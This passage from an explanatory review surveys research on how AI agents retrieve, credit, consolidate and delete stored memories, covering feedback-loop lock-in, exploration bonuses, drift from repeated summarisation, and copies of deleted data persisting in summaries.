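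When the model chose the actions, the visit counts passed the test on three of the four network types. Three runs on one type gave exponents between 2.35 and 2.41, although one narrowly failed the test. With an exponent of 2.35, about 2.5 times as many states reach a given number of visits as reach twice that number. None of the 54 sets of random-walk results fitted a pure power law. That comparison is uneven because a truncated curve has an extra adjustable parameter and fits more easily.

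Overall, use was no more concentrated when the model chose than when the agent moved at random. The busiest tenth of the states accounted for 43.8% of all use when the model chose and 47.7% when the agent moved at random. The two cases differed in how use was distributed among the busiest states.

Song and Cai also varied the retrieval method while the agent moved at random. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every state has the same count and approaches 1 if a single state has nearly all of the total count. The table shows the results for scale-free networks, in which a few states have many connections.

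| Retrieval method | Gini coefficient | Highest count divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 5.25 |
| Most recent items | 0.584 | 17.25 |
| Items for the same state, without preference | 0.595 | 17.00 |
| Frequently used items first | 0.633 | 38.00 |

Most of the coefficient's rise from 0.350 to 0.633 came from having retrieval at all. Favouring frequently used items added only 0.038, but it more than doubled the lead of the busiest state. In one of the other four types of network, this preference accounted for more than half of the rise. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

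The audit measures the concentration of retrieval only indirectly, because its formal definition counts visits to states, not retrievals of stored items. The control probably counts both. Retrieval can't affect where a random walker goes, so visits alone could not have produced the rise.

Even a large Gini coefficient doesn't show that some items are worth retrieving more often than others. If Pólya's urn started with many equally good items instead of two, the Gini coefficient of their retrievals would approach 0.5, and the most retrieved tenth of the items would receive about a third of all retrievals.

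### When failures break the loop

A system that learns from results can lower an item's score, whereas an urn model never removes a ball. Simsek tested whether this stops an item's lead from growing unchecked, using the same simulated store of 100 items as before. This time, items with a higher Memory Worth were more likely to be among the eight retrieved for each task. Some versions also reserved 5% or 10% of retrieval for uniform random choice.

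Retrieval did not concentrate on a few items. After 10,000 tasks, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true utility was between 0.895 and 0.899 in every version that used Memory Worth for retrieval, including the one that set aside no random choices. It was 0.890 when retrieval ignored Memory Worth. Simsek's explanation is that an overrated item is retrieved more often, is involved in more failures, and loses its advantage.

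The test was gentle, though. Simsek chose items by a softmax rule with a temperature of 3, which in its usual form means

$$P(m) \propto e^{\text{MW}(m)/3}.$$

Because eight items shared each result, their long-run values differed by only about 0.125, which made the best item about 4% more likely to be chosen than the worst. If the rule multiplied by 3 instead of dividing by 3, the figure would be about 45%. In either case, every item kept a real chance of retrieval even without the random reserve. Simsek acknowledges that the experiment used one temperature, a uniform pool of items and a world that never changed. It did not test sparse specialist items or items whose usefulness changes.

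A system that always retrieves the highest-valued item is much more likely to get stuck on a worse one. Suppose an agent succeeds at a recurring task 70% of the time with item A and would succeed 90% of the time with item B. Both start with a Memory Worth of 0.5. The agent happens to try A first, and from then on it retrieves whichever item has the higher value, staying with A if they tie. It switches to B only if A's failures ever outnumber its successes. The chance of that is $0.3/0.7$, or 43%, so 57% of the time the agent never tries the better item.

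If A succeeded only 40% of the time, its failures would eventually outnumber its successes, and the agent would retrieve B. Failures can thus displace an item whose success rate is below the starting value of an untried one, but they often leave a fairly good item in place when a better one exists.

### MEMOIR's credit and exploration bonus

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, built a system that gives items credit after use and also favours items it has rarely retrieved. The model's weights stay fixed. After each answer, the software estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed by calculating what fraction of the memory's distinct words appear in the answer. If this fraction is $\tau$, the memory's importance $w$ rises according to

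$$w \leftarrow \min\!\left(1,\; w + \frac{0.3\,\tau}{\text{rank}+1}\right).$$

When half of a memory's words appear in the answer, its importance rises by 0.075 if it ranked first, three times the 0.025 it would gain if it ranked fifth. Importance never falls, but it cannot exceed 1, so it can at most roughly double the part of the score that comes from similarity.

Anand and colleagues recognise that this creates a feedback loop, because memories already in use get more chances to earn credit. To counter it, they add an exploration bonus to each memory's score,

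$$b = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+t)}{1+n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of questions so far and $n$ is the number of times the software has retrieved the memory. This is a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard way of choosing among options whose value is uncertain. After 190 questions, a memory that has never come up gets a bonus of 0.115, one with nine retrievals gets 0.036, and one with 99 gets 0.011. The bonus is small beside the possible effect of importance, so it mostly decides between memories that would otherwise score about the same.

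The test used 1,905 LoCoMo questions from ten long conversations. The system answered each conversation's questions in order and kept its credit from one question to the next. Without credit or bonus, evidence recall, the share of the needed memories that appeared among the top five, was 58.82%.

| Version | Change in recall, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit without the bonus | +0.42 | −0.12 to +0.96 |
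| Credit after every answer, with the bonus | +1.13 | +0.21 to +2.05 |
| Credit only after confident answers, with the bonus | +1.50 | +0.41 to +2.59 |
| Credit based on the correct answers, with the bonus | +1.84 | +0.52 to +3.16 |

These figures suggest that exploration helps, but they don't establish it. The first two versions differ by 0.71 points, and Anand and colleagues did not test that difference separately. They also did not report a version with the bonus but without credit. They propose the third version for real use, since a deployed agent has no list of correct answers. Its largest gain, 7.17 points, was on questions that combine several pieces of evidence.

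The reported gain over plain similarity search is 11.92 points. Credit and exploration account for at most 1.84 of those points, and the rest comes from other parts of the search, such as keyword matching. On LongMemEval, each question comes with a fresh store, so credit could not carry over from one question to the next.

Word overlap between a memory and the answer is a crude measure of whether the memory helped. Its correlation with successful retrieval of the evidence was 0.447. Removing one memory at a time and measuring the effect on the answer gave a correlation of 0.493 but took ten times as long. Overlap can miss a paraphrase, and it can credit a memory for sharing words with a wrong answer. Requiring the model to be confident in its answer helps only if that confidence is well founded.

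But overlap does give each memory its own credit, whereas the items MemRL retrieves all share one reward. This difference may explain why exploration seemed to help in MEMOIR but gave emptied items more undeserved utility in Yang and colleagues' tests of MemRL. In MEMOIR, an irrelevant memory that happens to be retrieved gets little credit, and its exploration bonus shrinks by 29% after that first retrieval.

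### Decay, deletion and replacement in MEMOIR

Another possible way to reduce a memory's early lead is to lower its importance gradually with age. When Anand and colleagues tried this, recall fell by only 0.28 points overall but by 5.92 points on questions that need several pieces of evidence. Requiring a memory to earn credit repeatedly before it counted lowered recall on those questions by 4.60 points, and limiting how many memories could hold credit lowered it by 5.26 points. Recall on these questions probably fell because a memory can go unused for many sessions and then be needed to connect two others. Giving more credit for uses that were further apart, an idea based on the spacing effect, barely changed recall (−0.06 points).

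Deletion carried a greater risk. A separate language model flagged information loss in 83.9% of 174 deletions of seemingly redundant items and in 63.6% of 404 deletions made to save space. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, deleted most of their agents' stored attempts with little effect on accuracy. The two results are compatible because a past attempt is often one of many similar examples, while a remark in a conversation may be the only record of a fact.

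The final system therefore leaves out both kinds of deletion and merges similar memories, but only if a panel of model prompts judges that the merged text keeps every fact. A separate check found no losses in 100 such merges, compared with 18 in 100 merges without the panel. A merged memory takes the highest importance and retrieval count among its sources, so it keeps their influence and doesn't get the large exploration bonus of a new item. Starting merged memories at zero importance lowered recall by 0.20 points.

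MEMOIR can also retire a fact that a newer one replaces. It looks for two very similar memories with signs of a contradiction, then asks the model in three different ways whether the newer one makes the older one outdated. If at least two of the three answers are yes, it marks the older memory as inactive and passes half of its importance to the newer one. It keeps the older text in an archive so that a mistake can be reversed.

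The paper is inconsistent about the evidence for this step. The section that introduces it describes a full-scale evaluation as pending, but the next section reports that the step prevented 82.9% of retrievals of outdated facts (68 of 82). The conclusion then calls the full-scale evaluation future work. The 82.9% figure comes from a test in the appendix, which Anand and colleagues label preliminary even though it covers the same ten conversations as the main results. In that test, the system retired 24 memories, and overall recall stayed almost the same. The separate check found none of the 24 retirements wrong, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

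### Sampling from uncertain estimates

A count-based bonus treats all rarely used items alike. The system that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* instead estimates each item's utility and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. They designed it to counter "cold-start inequity", their term for the disadvantage of new items under a rule like MemRL's that always selects the highest-scoring items.

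Their remedy is a version of Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. Each item has a mean utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. For each task, the software draws a random value from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and scores the item by

$$0.9 \times \text{similarity} + 0.1 \times \text{drawn value}.$$

A new item takes its starting mean from its ten nearest neighbours in the store and gets a variance of at least 0.1. For example, a new item with a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10 might compete with an equally similar item that has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.01 after about 90 retrievals. Ranking by the means would always put the older item first, but sampling puts the new item first about 38% of the time. The sampled value has only a small weight, so the new item's typical random swing can offset a similarity gap of only about 0.035. This limits the exploration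 to items with nearly equal similarity.

The feedback is also different from MemRL's. The agent attempts each task with and without the retrieved items, and the result $r$ is the difference between the two scores. An easy task that the agent would have solved anyway therefore earns the items nothing. The software then updates

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{\sigma^2 r + \mu}{\sigma^2 + 1}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}.$$

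All items retrieved together share the same $r$, which is −1 if the agent fails with them but would have succeeded without them. The new item's mean then falls from 0.20 to 0.09, while the older one's falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. Long use makes an estimate steadier, but also harder to correct if the item stops being useful.

Wu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, build up its memory on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and then tested it on 500 others. It answered 52.4% correctly with their retrieval method, 50.4% with MemRL's, and 47.8% with retrieval by similarity alone. They attribute the two-point gain over MemRL to exploration. But MemRL also differs in how it sets and updates its estimates, so exploration may not explain the whole gain.

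In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also combine similarity, past utility and an exploration bonus. Their agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning on four benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop. But they trained the model's weights and rewarded partial progress as well, so the results are weak evidence of what the bonus would do for a model whose weights stay fixed.

Retrieving more items is a weaker form of exploration. Behnam points out that if the ranking for a request stays the same, each longer list contains all the shorter ones. The top item is then in every list, so the software must sometimes omit it for the log to record how the agent performs without it.

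### Telling luck from good selection

Heavy use of a few memories can also be what a user needs. If someone books a train every month and always wants a window seat, the software should retrieve that preference each time.

Song and Cai found some evidence that deliberate concentration can help. They gave the item ranked $r$ a share of the context space proportional to $1/r$, so with ten items the first would get 34% and the last 3.4%. They kept the lower-ranked items as a short summary. With almost the same number of tokens, the agent mispredicted the next state 21.4% of the time, compared with 23.6% when every rank got an equal share and 26.7% when they reversed the ranking. Predictions for the least visited half of the states also improved, although 80.5% of them were still wrong.

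Running the same tasks several times in different orders can help distinguish luck from quality. If the same items dominate each time, quality is probably the reason, provided the feedback separates them from items that merely accompany them. If different items dominate, early luck is the better explanation. The overall degree of concentration can't show which explanation is right, because an urn model with many equally good items produces nearly the same spread of shares in every run, even though different items dominate. Song and Cai's three similar exponents therefore don't show that the same states dominated each time.

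Lock-in is most likely when similar requests recur, the software always retrieves the top-scoring items, and the top item works well enough that failures never lower its score below that of an untried item. It gets worse if scores can only rise. It also gets worse if feedback credits everything in the context, because such feedback can keep an item in the memory-reward trap. The most direct remedy is to retrieve neglected items occasionally, but this works only if the feedback can distinguish an item that helped from one that was merely present. In the Lisbon case, the agent would sometimes have to search for a hotel without the guesthouse record in its context. If the user still kept choosing guesthouses at about 60 euros a night, that would justify continuing to retrieve the record.

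## What happens when an agent keeps summarising and rewriting its memories?

When a language model repeatedly summarises and rewrites an agent's memory, the memory often becomes more useful at first and then less useful. This can happen even if every original record was correct. Researchers use the term "consolidation" for merging or rewriting stored items into fewer, more general ones. For example, a model might replace 20 hotel bookings with one line about the hotels a user likes.

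Some loss is unavoidable. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) explains why with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X).$$

Here $X$ is the original history, $Z$ is the compressed version, and $A$ is the answer to some later question. $I(A; X)$ measures how much knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the answer. A summary therefore cannot hold more information about the answer than the history it came from. The model must also write the summary before anyone asks the question, so the details most likely to be lost are those that seem minor at the time, such as exact values, units and rejected options.

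*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes one such loss. GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary of a user's conversations, which included the user's loyalty to a skincare brand. The line about the brand began at word 136 of 340 in session 8, and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. Every rewrite in the next five sessions ran over the word limit, so each time the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end, regardless of their importance, and the brand disappeared. By session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

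### How a statement changes as a model rewrites it

Rewriting can also change what a statement means. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. The agent summarises this as "likes spicy food", later rewrites it as "loves very spicy food", and then suggests ghost pepper wings.

They call this semantic drift and propose to measure it as

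$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T),\, E(K_{\text{true}})\big),$$

where $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates, $K_{\text{true}}$ is what it ought to say, and $E$ turns each into an embedding. The measure is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way. In practice, an unedited log of past observations would stand in for $K_{\text{true}}$. Lam and colleagues have not tested the measure, and it might miss their own example. Sentences about mild and very spicy food have closely related meanings, so their embeddings may be close too. A change to one preference would also barely move the embedding of a whole store.

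In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured drift as models extracted memories from conversations and then rewrote them. They checked for errors in when something happened and in whether it was planned, uncertain or real.

| Model | Timing errors at extraction | Timing errors by round 4 | Status errors at extraction | Status errors by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
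| Qwen3-30B | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao describe these figures as trends rather than proof that rewriting caused the errors, because the records and the models' settings also varied between rounds.

A model can go wrong the first time it writes a memory. In one example, a conversation included two separate details: Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, and she had a supportive social network. The model stored a memory that she was actively building the academy and that her network supported the effort. Both parts have some basis in the conversation, but nothing in it showed that she had started work on the academy or that her network was supporting it.

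Such errors are common and hard to filter out. Of 391 memories that Liu and Zhao could classify, 78 lacked support in the earlier conversation. When they had three models check the memories before storage, the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. When Gemma also had to verify four extra details, all true, it rejected most of the valid memories, and its acceptance rate for them fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. A panel of checks like the one MEMOIR uses before merging items therefore needs to be tested both for accepting errors and for rejecting valid memories.

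### One pass or a stream of updates

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how repeatedly consolidating memories affects an agent's performance. They used several published methods that turn trajectories into written lessons. During testing, they put all the lessons in the context, so bad results could not be due to a failure to retrieve the right lesson.

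The main comparison was between two ways of presenting the same trajectories. In one-pass consolidation, the model receives them all at once and writes the memory. In streamed consolidation, it receives a few at a time and updates the memory after each batch, as an agent in continuous use would have to. On ALFWorld, the streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points lower than the one-pass memories.

On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini updated its memory after every four trajectories. Whatever the size limit on the memory, its score rose until about step 20 and then declined through step 100, sometimes falling below its score without memory. On WebShop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after learning from 8 examples but only 0.20 after learning from 128, the same as with no memory. When the memory kept the trajectories themselves, performance did not decline like this as the memory grew.

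A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 build a memory for ALFWorld and GPT-5-nano continue updating it. Three models all did worse with the updated memory. Because GPT-5-nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, the decline could be due to the repeated updates, the weaker model writing them, or both.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

Zhang and colleagues tested repeated consolidation on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, fed them through the consolidation process with the correct solutions, then tested GPT-5.4 on them again. After ten rounds, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to about 54%. With a one-pass memory, it stayed at 100%.

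The body of the paper gives GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles as 46%, and its graph shows accuracy falling to 52.6%, or 10 of 19 puzzles. The 54% failure rate in the abstract must therefore be the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment ten times. Streamed memories again scored lower, averaging 55.8% compared with 70.0% for one-pass memories, which had earlier come close to 100%.

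Part of the fall from 100% may come from how the puzzles were chosen. GPT-5.4 doesn't solve the same puzzles every time, so if a set is chosen because the model solved all of it, the score will tend to drop on a second attempt, even without memory. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer comparison because it includes an average over ten runs without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
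|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Consolidated, after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Consolidated, after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, average accuracy had barely changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time to average 55.1%. The memory seems to have made it more reliable on some puzzles while steering it away from the answer on others. After ten rounds, average accuracy was 20 points lower than without memory, well outside the variation between runs.

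### Newer models and other memory systems

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models manage memory better by giving a coding agent, OpenCode, full control over its own memory. The agent could inspect, revise and delete anything in it. They ran the agent with four models on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
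| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher with memory than without it. This contradicts the table caption in the paper, which states that every model fell to or below its score without memory. GPT-5.5 initially improved by only one puzzle.

Comparing the final score with the best one also exaggerates the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. The declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 11 puzzles each, are harder to attribute to chance. A broader test of seven memory systems on AppWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld has the same problem. Every system finished below its best score in at least one setting, by up to 50 points, but this measure can only show a decline or no change.

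Zhang and colleagues also tested whether context length had caused the loss of accuracy. Filling the context with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. They then searched automatically for a better prompt, which raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. This prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to trust its own reasoning if the two conflicted. It thus recovered some of the lost accuracy by reducing the memory's influence.

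### Three causes of faulty lessons

The first cause Zhang and colleagues identify is poor grouping. A model may combine experiences that look alike but require different methods. When GPT-5.4 could choose which puzzles to keep in their original form, it kept examples of all six types only after seeing 568 puzzles. It often merged lessons from different types when it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles.

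A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, lessons from one kind of task misled the agent on similar kinds, for example between tasks that only require moving an object and tasks that require cleaning it first. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared a single memory covering all the tasks so far with a fresh memory for each task. The agent scored 203 fewer points in total with the single memory, which accumulated overgeneralised items at about five times the rate of the fresh memories and worthless items at about 20 times.

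A model that sees only a narrow range of tasks may write lessons that fit those examples too closely. In the ARC-AGI tests, these lessons still worked on exact repeats of the tasks but failed on simple variations.

Even one faulty item can noticeably harm performance. On WebShop, one stored workflow encouraged the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product, and deleting it raised the success rate.

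### Which part of an update does the damage?

Zhang and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when updating its memory. They gave it one ARC-AGI puzzle and its solution at a time, for 400 steps, then tested it on new puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
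| Only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%, so even the memory it could rewrite freely was no worse than having none.

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging part of the process. Preventing the model from rewriting lessons, while still letting it add and delete them, raised accuracy by 20.8 points. But when the model could only add lessons, hiding the earlier ones from it raised accuracy by 20.0 points. Earlier lessons apparently bias new ones even when the model can't rewrite the old ones. Hiding them did not help when the model received eight puzzles at a time, perhaps because it then made far fewer updates and seeing the old lessons helped it place the new material.

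The paper attributes the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 76.6% is for solutions written as computer code. Solutions written in ordinary language scored 70.4%, practically the same as the best lessons.

Updating the memory less often helped. When the model had to consolidate at every update, its score rose from 43.2% with one puzzle per update to 59.0% with 32. A larger batch makes it easier to see which puzzles belong together and means fewer rewrites.

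Letting the model decide when to consolidate had less consistent effects. In one set of tests, agents that could keep original puzzles as well as lessons generally did better than agents that had to turn everything into lessons. Most of the benefit came from the original puzzles. But over ten repeated runs, agents that could choose scored higher than agents forced to consolidate when there was one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%) and lower when there were eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

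### How a deleted rule can come back

An agent can relearn a mistaken lesson after it has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose a model infers from the Lisbon booking that the user only wants cheap guesthouses. On the next trip, the agent therefore searches only for cheap guesthouses, and the user picks one. The software stores a record of the search and the booking. Later, a model reads the stored records, finds only cheap guesthouses, and infers the same rule again. Deleting the original rule would not have prevented this, because its effects were already in the records.

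Xiong and colleagues observed error propagation, in which an agent copies a mistake directly from a retrieved attempt. In error reproduction, the mistake affects the agent's actions, and a model then writes it down again as a new rule. The new rule can seem well supported because several attempts agree with it, even though the original mistake influenced all of them.

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps trajectories and their results but no abstractions. For each task, the software retrieves relevant trajectories and uses them in one of four ways:

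- It gives them to the agent directly.
- It has a model extract patterns of action from successful attempts.
- It has a model write a broader plan from successful attempts.
- It has a model write warnings from failed attempts, with a success for contrast if one is available.

After the task, the software stores the new trajectory and discards any guidance the model wrote. The next task starts again from the stored trajectories.

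The software chooses among the four methods by looking at up to ten similar past tasks. For each method $\mu$, it computes

$$U(\mu) = \hat{r}(\mu) + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}},$$

where $N$ is the number of similar tasks it found and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used that method. The average reward $\hat{r}(\mu)$ gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the method needed an extra model call. The second term is an exploration bonus like MEMOIR's.

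Suppose the software finds ten similar tasks and weights them equally. Warnings from failed attempts were used for two of the tasks, and both succeeded, so that method scores 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. Trajectories were used directly for four, and three succeeded, so that method scores 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13. The software would choose the warnings unless another method scored higher.

### Results of discarding abstractions

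Wang and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three models. In each of ten rounds, the agent did 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

Anti-Persistence succeeded 59.9% of the time on average across the nine combinations of model and environment. Keeping trajectories alone averaged 53.5%, keeping abstractions alone 49.0%, and keeping both 49.3%. Adding abstractions to stored trajectories therefore lowered the average success rate by about four points. Anti-Persistence also averaged slightly fewer model calls per task than keeping trajectories alone, about 9.3 versus 9.5.

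Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations, and both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes notes about its failures, scored 98.0% to Anti-Persistence's 97.3%. On ScienceWorld, keeping both trajectories and abstractions scored 56.3% to Anti-Persistence's 54.1%. Both gaps are small relative to the variation between runs, but in the ScienceWorld case stored abstractions did no apparent harm.

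Unlike the other memory designs, Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its trajectories, which could explain part of its lead. A more direct test changed only whether the software discarded the guidance after the task or stored it for later retrieval.

| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
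| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance hurt in all four cases, and it hurt the weaker Llama model most. This is good evidence that reusing old guidance harmed these agents, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from error reproduction, because directly retrieving a rule written for a different task can also mislead an agent.

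The evidence for error reproduction is much weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged an abstraction as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved that abstraction than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, a new abstraction was more likely to be flagged if a flagged abstraction had been in the agent's context when it produced the records behind the new one. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

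Wang and colleagues say that this association does not establish causation. Task difficulty could produce it, much as it distorted Simsek's measure of Memory Worth. If the agent retrieves both an old rule and a newer one mainly for hard tasks, both will appear harmful, even if neither is wrong. Wang and colleagues also lack the group sizes and did not check the totals against detailed logs. To test the mechanism directly, researchers could plant a false rule in some runs but not others, delete it, and count how often a model writes it again.

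Anti-Persistence might not pass such a test, because its temporary guidance shapes the trajectories it stores. The agent cannot retrieve an old rule directly, but a model that reads those trajectories could infer the rule again, including any error in it.

### Raw records or abstractions?

Zhang and colleagues found that keeping only raw records often worked better than abstracting from them. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 51.6% without memory, 91.1% with all the stored trajectories in its context, and between 57.1% and 75.3% with three methods that turned trajectories into lessons. The paper labels the trajectories as summarised, so the main difference may be that the records were kept separate rather than completely unedited.

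Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents will eventually need abstraction. A raw history grows without limit, while the context has a fixed size and longer inputs require more computation. Agents also find it hard to solve a new kind of problem by combining parts of several old attempts. A good rule can express what those attempts have in common without their incidental details.

Some results support this argument. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from a method called ACE and at most 70% with any selection of trajectories. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The correct skills helped more than the incorrect ones hurt, although the difference between 23% and 20% is only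 one task.

*Retain or Consolidate?* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest explanation for the mixed results. It compares original records with compressed versions of the same evidence on questions from LongMemEval, varying the space available in the context. With room for 32 tokens, the original records gave 4.0% correct answers and an abstraction gave 52.0%. With room for 256 tokens, the original records scored 8 to 11 points higher than the three kinds of compressed text.

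They divide the effect of compression into two parts:

$$\Delta U = C + R.$$

$C$ is the gain from including evidence that would not otherwise fit. $R$ is the effect of compressing evidence that would have fitted anyway, and it is usually negative because compression may omit a detail. At 128 tokens, all the evidence fitted for only about half of the questions. Merging the records raised accuracy by 32.4 points when the evidence did not fit and lowered it by 14.5 points when it did.

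On LoCoMo, where the evidence is shorter, the original records caught up at a smaller budget. The amount of space therefore matters only relative to the length of the evidence. This helps reconcile Kang and colleagues' results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who could fit all their trajectories in the context. Kang and colleagues' results favour compressing records when space is short. But they supplied the right evidence in their main tests, and they compressed each set of evidence only once, so they did not test what happens when a model repeatedly compresses its own summaries.

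Du recommends supplementing summaries with a separate store of complete records. Microsoft's *Memora* separates the content of a memory from the information used to find it, so searches can use general terms while the memory keeps its specific details. *SUMONE* (2026) aims to improve the summaries themselves. It trains the model that writes them by hiding parts of the original history and testing how well the summary helps to reconstruct those parts. This reduces how much information each summary loses, but repeated summaries could still accumulate errors.

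Keeping the records also lets an agent correct mistakes. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model can recover from an error only if its memory kept enough of the source, however capable the model is. For example, if an agent stores only the total cost of a trip and the user later corrects the price of one night, the agent can't work out the new total because it no longer has the old price.

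Lam and colleagues propose using a permanent log to correct the memory at regular intervals. If each update adds at most $\varepsilon$ of drift, $T$ updates can add up to $T\varepsilon$. Correcting the memory every $N$ updates would limit the drift to about $N\varepsilon$, plus any error left by the correction. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a thousand updates could produce a drift of 1, but a correction every 50 updates would limit it to about 0.05, plus that remaining error. This assumes the correction works equally well every time. If a language model makes the correction by rereading a long log, it could introduce new errors of the kind the correction is meant to remove.

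Lam and colleagues' design also rejects updates that contradict a protected set of core facts. This might not prevent the change from mild to very spicy food, because no single step has to contradict those facts. They present the design as a proposal and list its expected benefits as hypotheses for others to test.

### Copies that survive deletion

A permanent log makes it harder for an agent to forget something at a user's request, because the information may exist both in the log and in summaries made from it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested what happens when the software deletes only the original record. They inserted random codes into conversations from LongMemEval, had a model summarise the conversations, deleted the codes from the original text, and tried to make the agent reveal them.

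The test used 50 conversation histories. After the software deleted only the original record, codes were still recoverable from the summaries in about 20% of cases, about the same rate as before the deletion. The rate fell to zero when the software also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, deleted the code from them, or replaced the code with a redaction mark.

The 20% figure probably underestimates the problem for ordinary personal facts. A model summarising a conversation is probably more likely to keep an allergy or a home address than a random code. Chen and colleagues also counted only exact copies. Searching for exact text is enough to remove a code, but it would miss a summary that states a personal fact in different words.

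Summaries had one privacy advantage in the same experiments. Before any deletion, storing key facts instead of the full conversation reduced code recovery by about 60%, while the agent's ability to answer questions about the user fell by only about five points. A summary can therefore expose less information overall but make a particular fact harder to erase.

Deleting every copy of the remark about saving money would still leave the guesthouse booking, and a model could infer the preference again from that. To prevent this, the software would need to track which actions the remark had influenced.

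### Confining each rewrite to part of the store

In *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, Inhar (2026) accepts that long-running agents must compress their memories, but argues that each update should affect only a small part of the store. Inhar defines interference as the expected difference between the agent's behaviour before and after an update. If the update doesn't change which parts the software retrieves, interference depends on how likely a request is to retrieve the changed part.

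If a store has 20 separate parts and each request uses one of them, all equally often, rewriting one part can change the agent's behaviour on at most 5% of requests. If the agent instead keeps one summary that goes into every context, a bad rewrite can affect every request. With separate parts, a model updating the user's hotel preferences also could not damage a note about an allergy stored in a different part.

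Inhar's paper is a position paper, but two results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with its argument. Consolidating each type of ALFWorld task separately worked better than consolidating them together, and fresh memories for each ScienceWorld task worked better than a single accumulated one. But the experiences have to be grouped correctly, and models were bad at deciding which ones belong together. Smaller groups also contain a narrower range of examples, and lessons drawn from a narrow range fitted old puzzles too closely. Confining each rewrite to one group limits how many requests a bad lesson can affect, but the model may still write bad lessons within each group.

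## Do old memories give way when the facts change?

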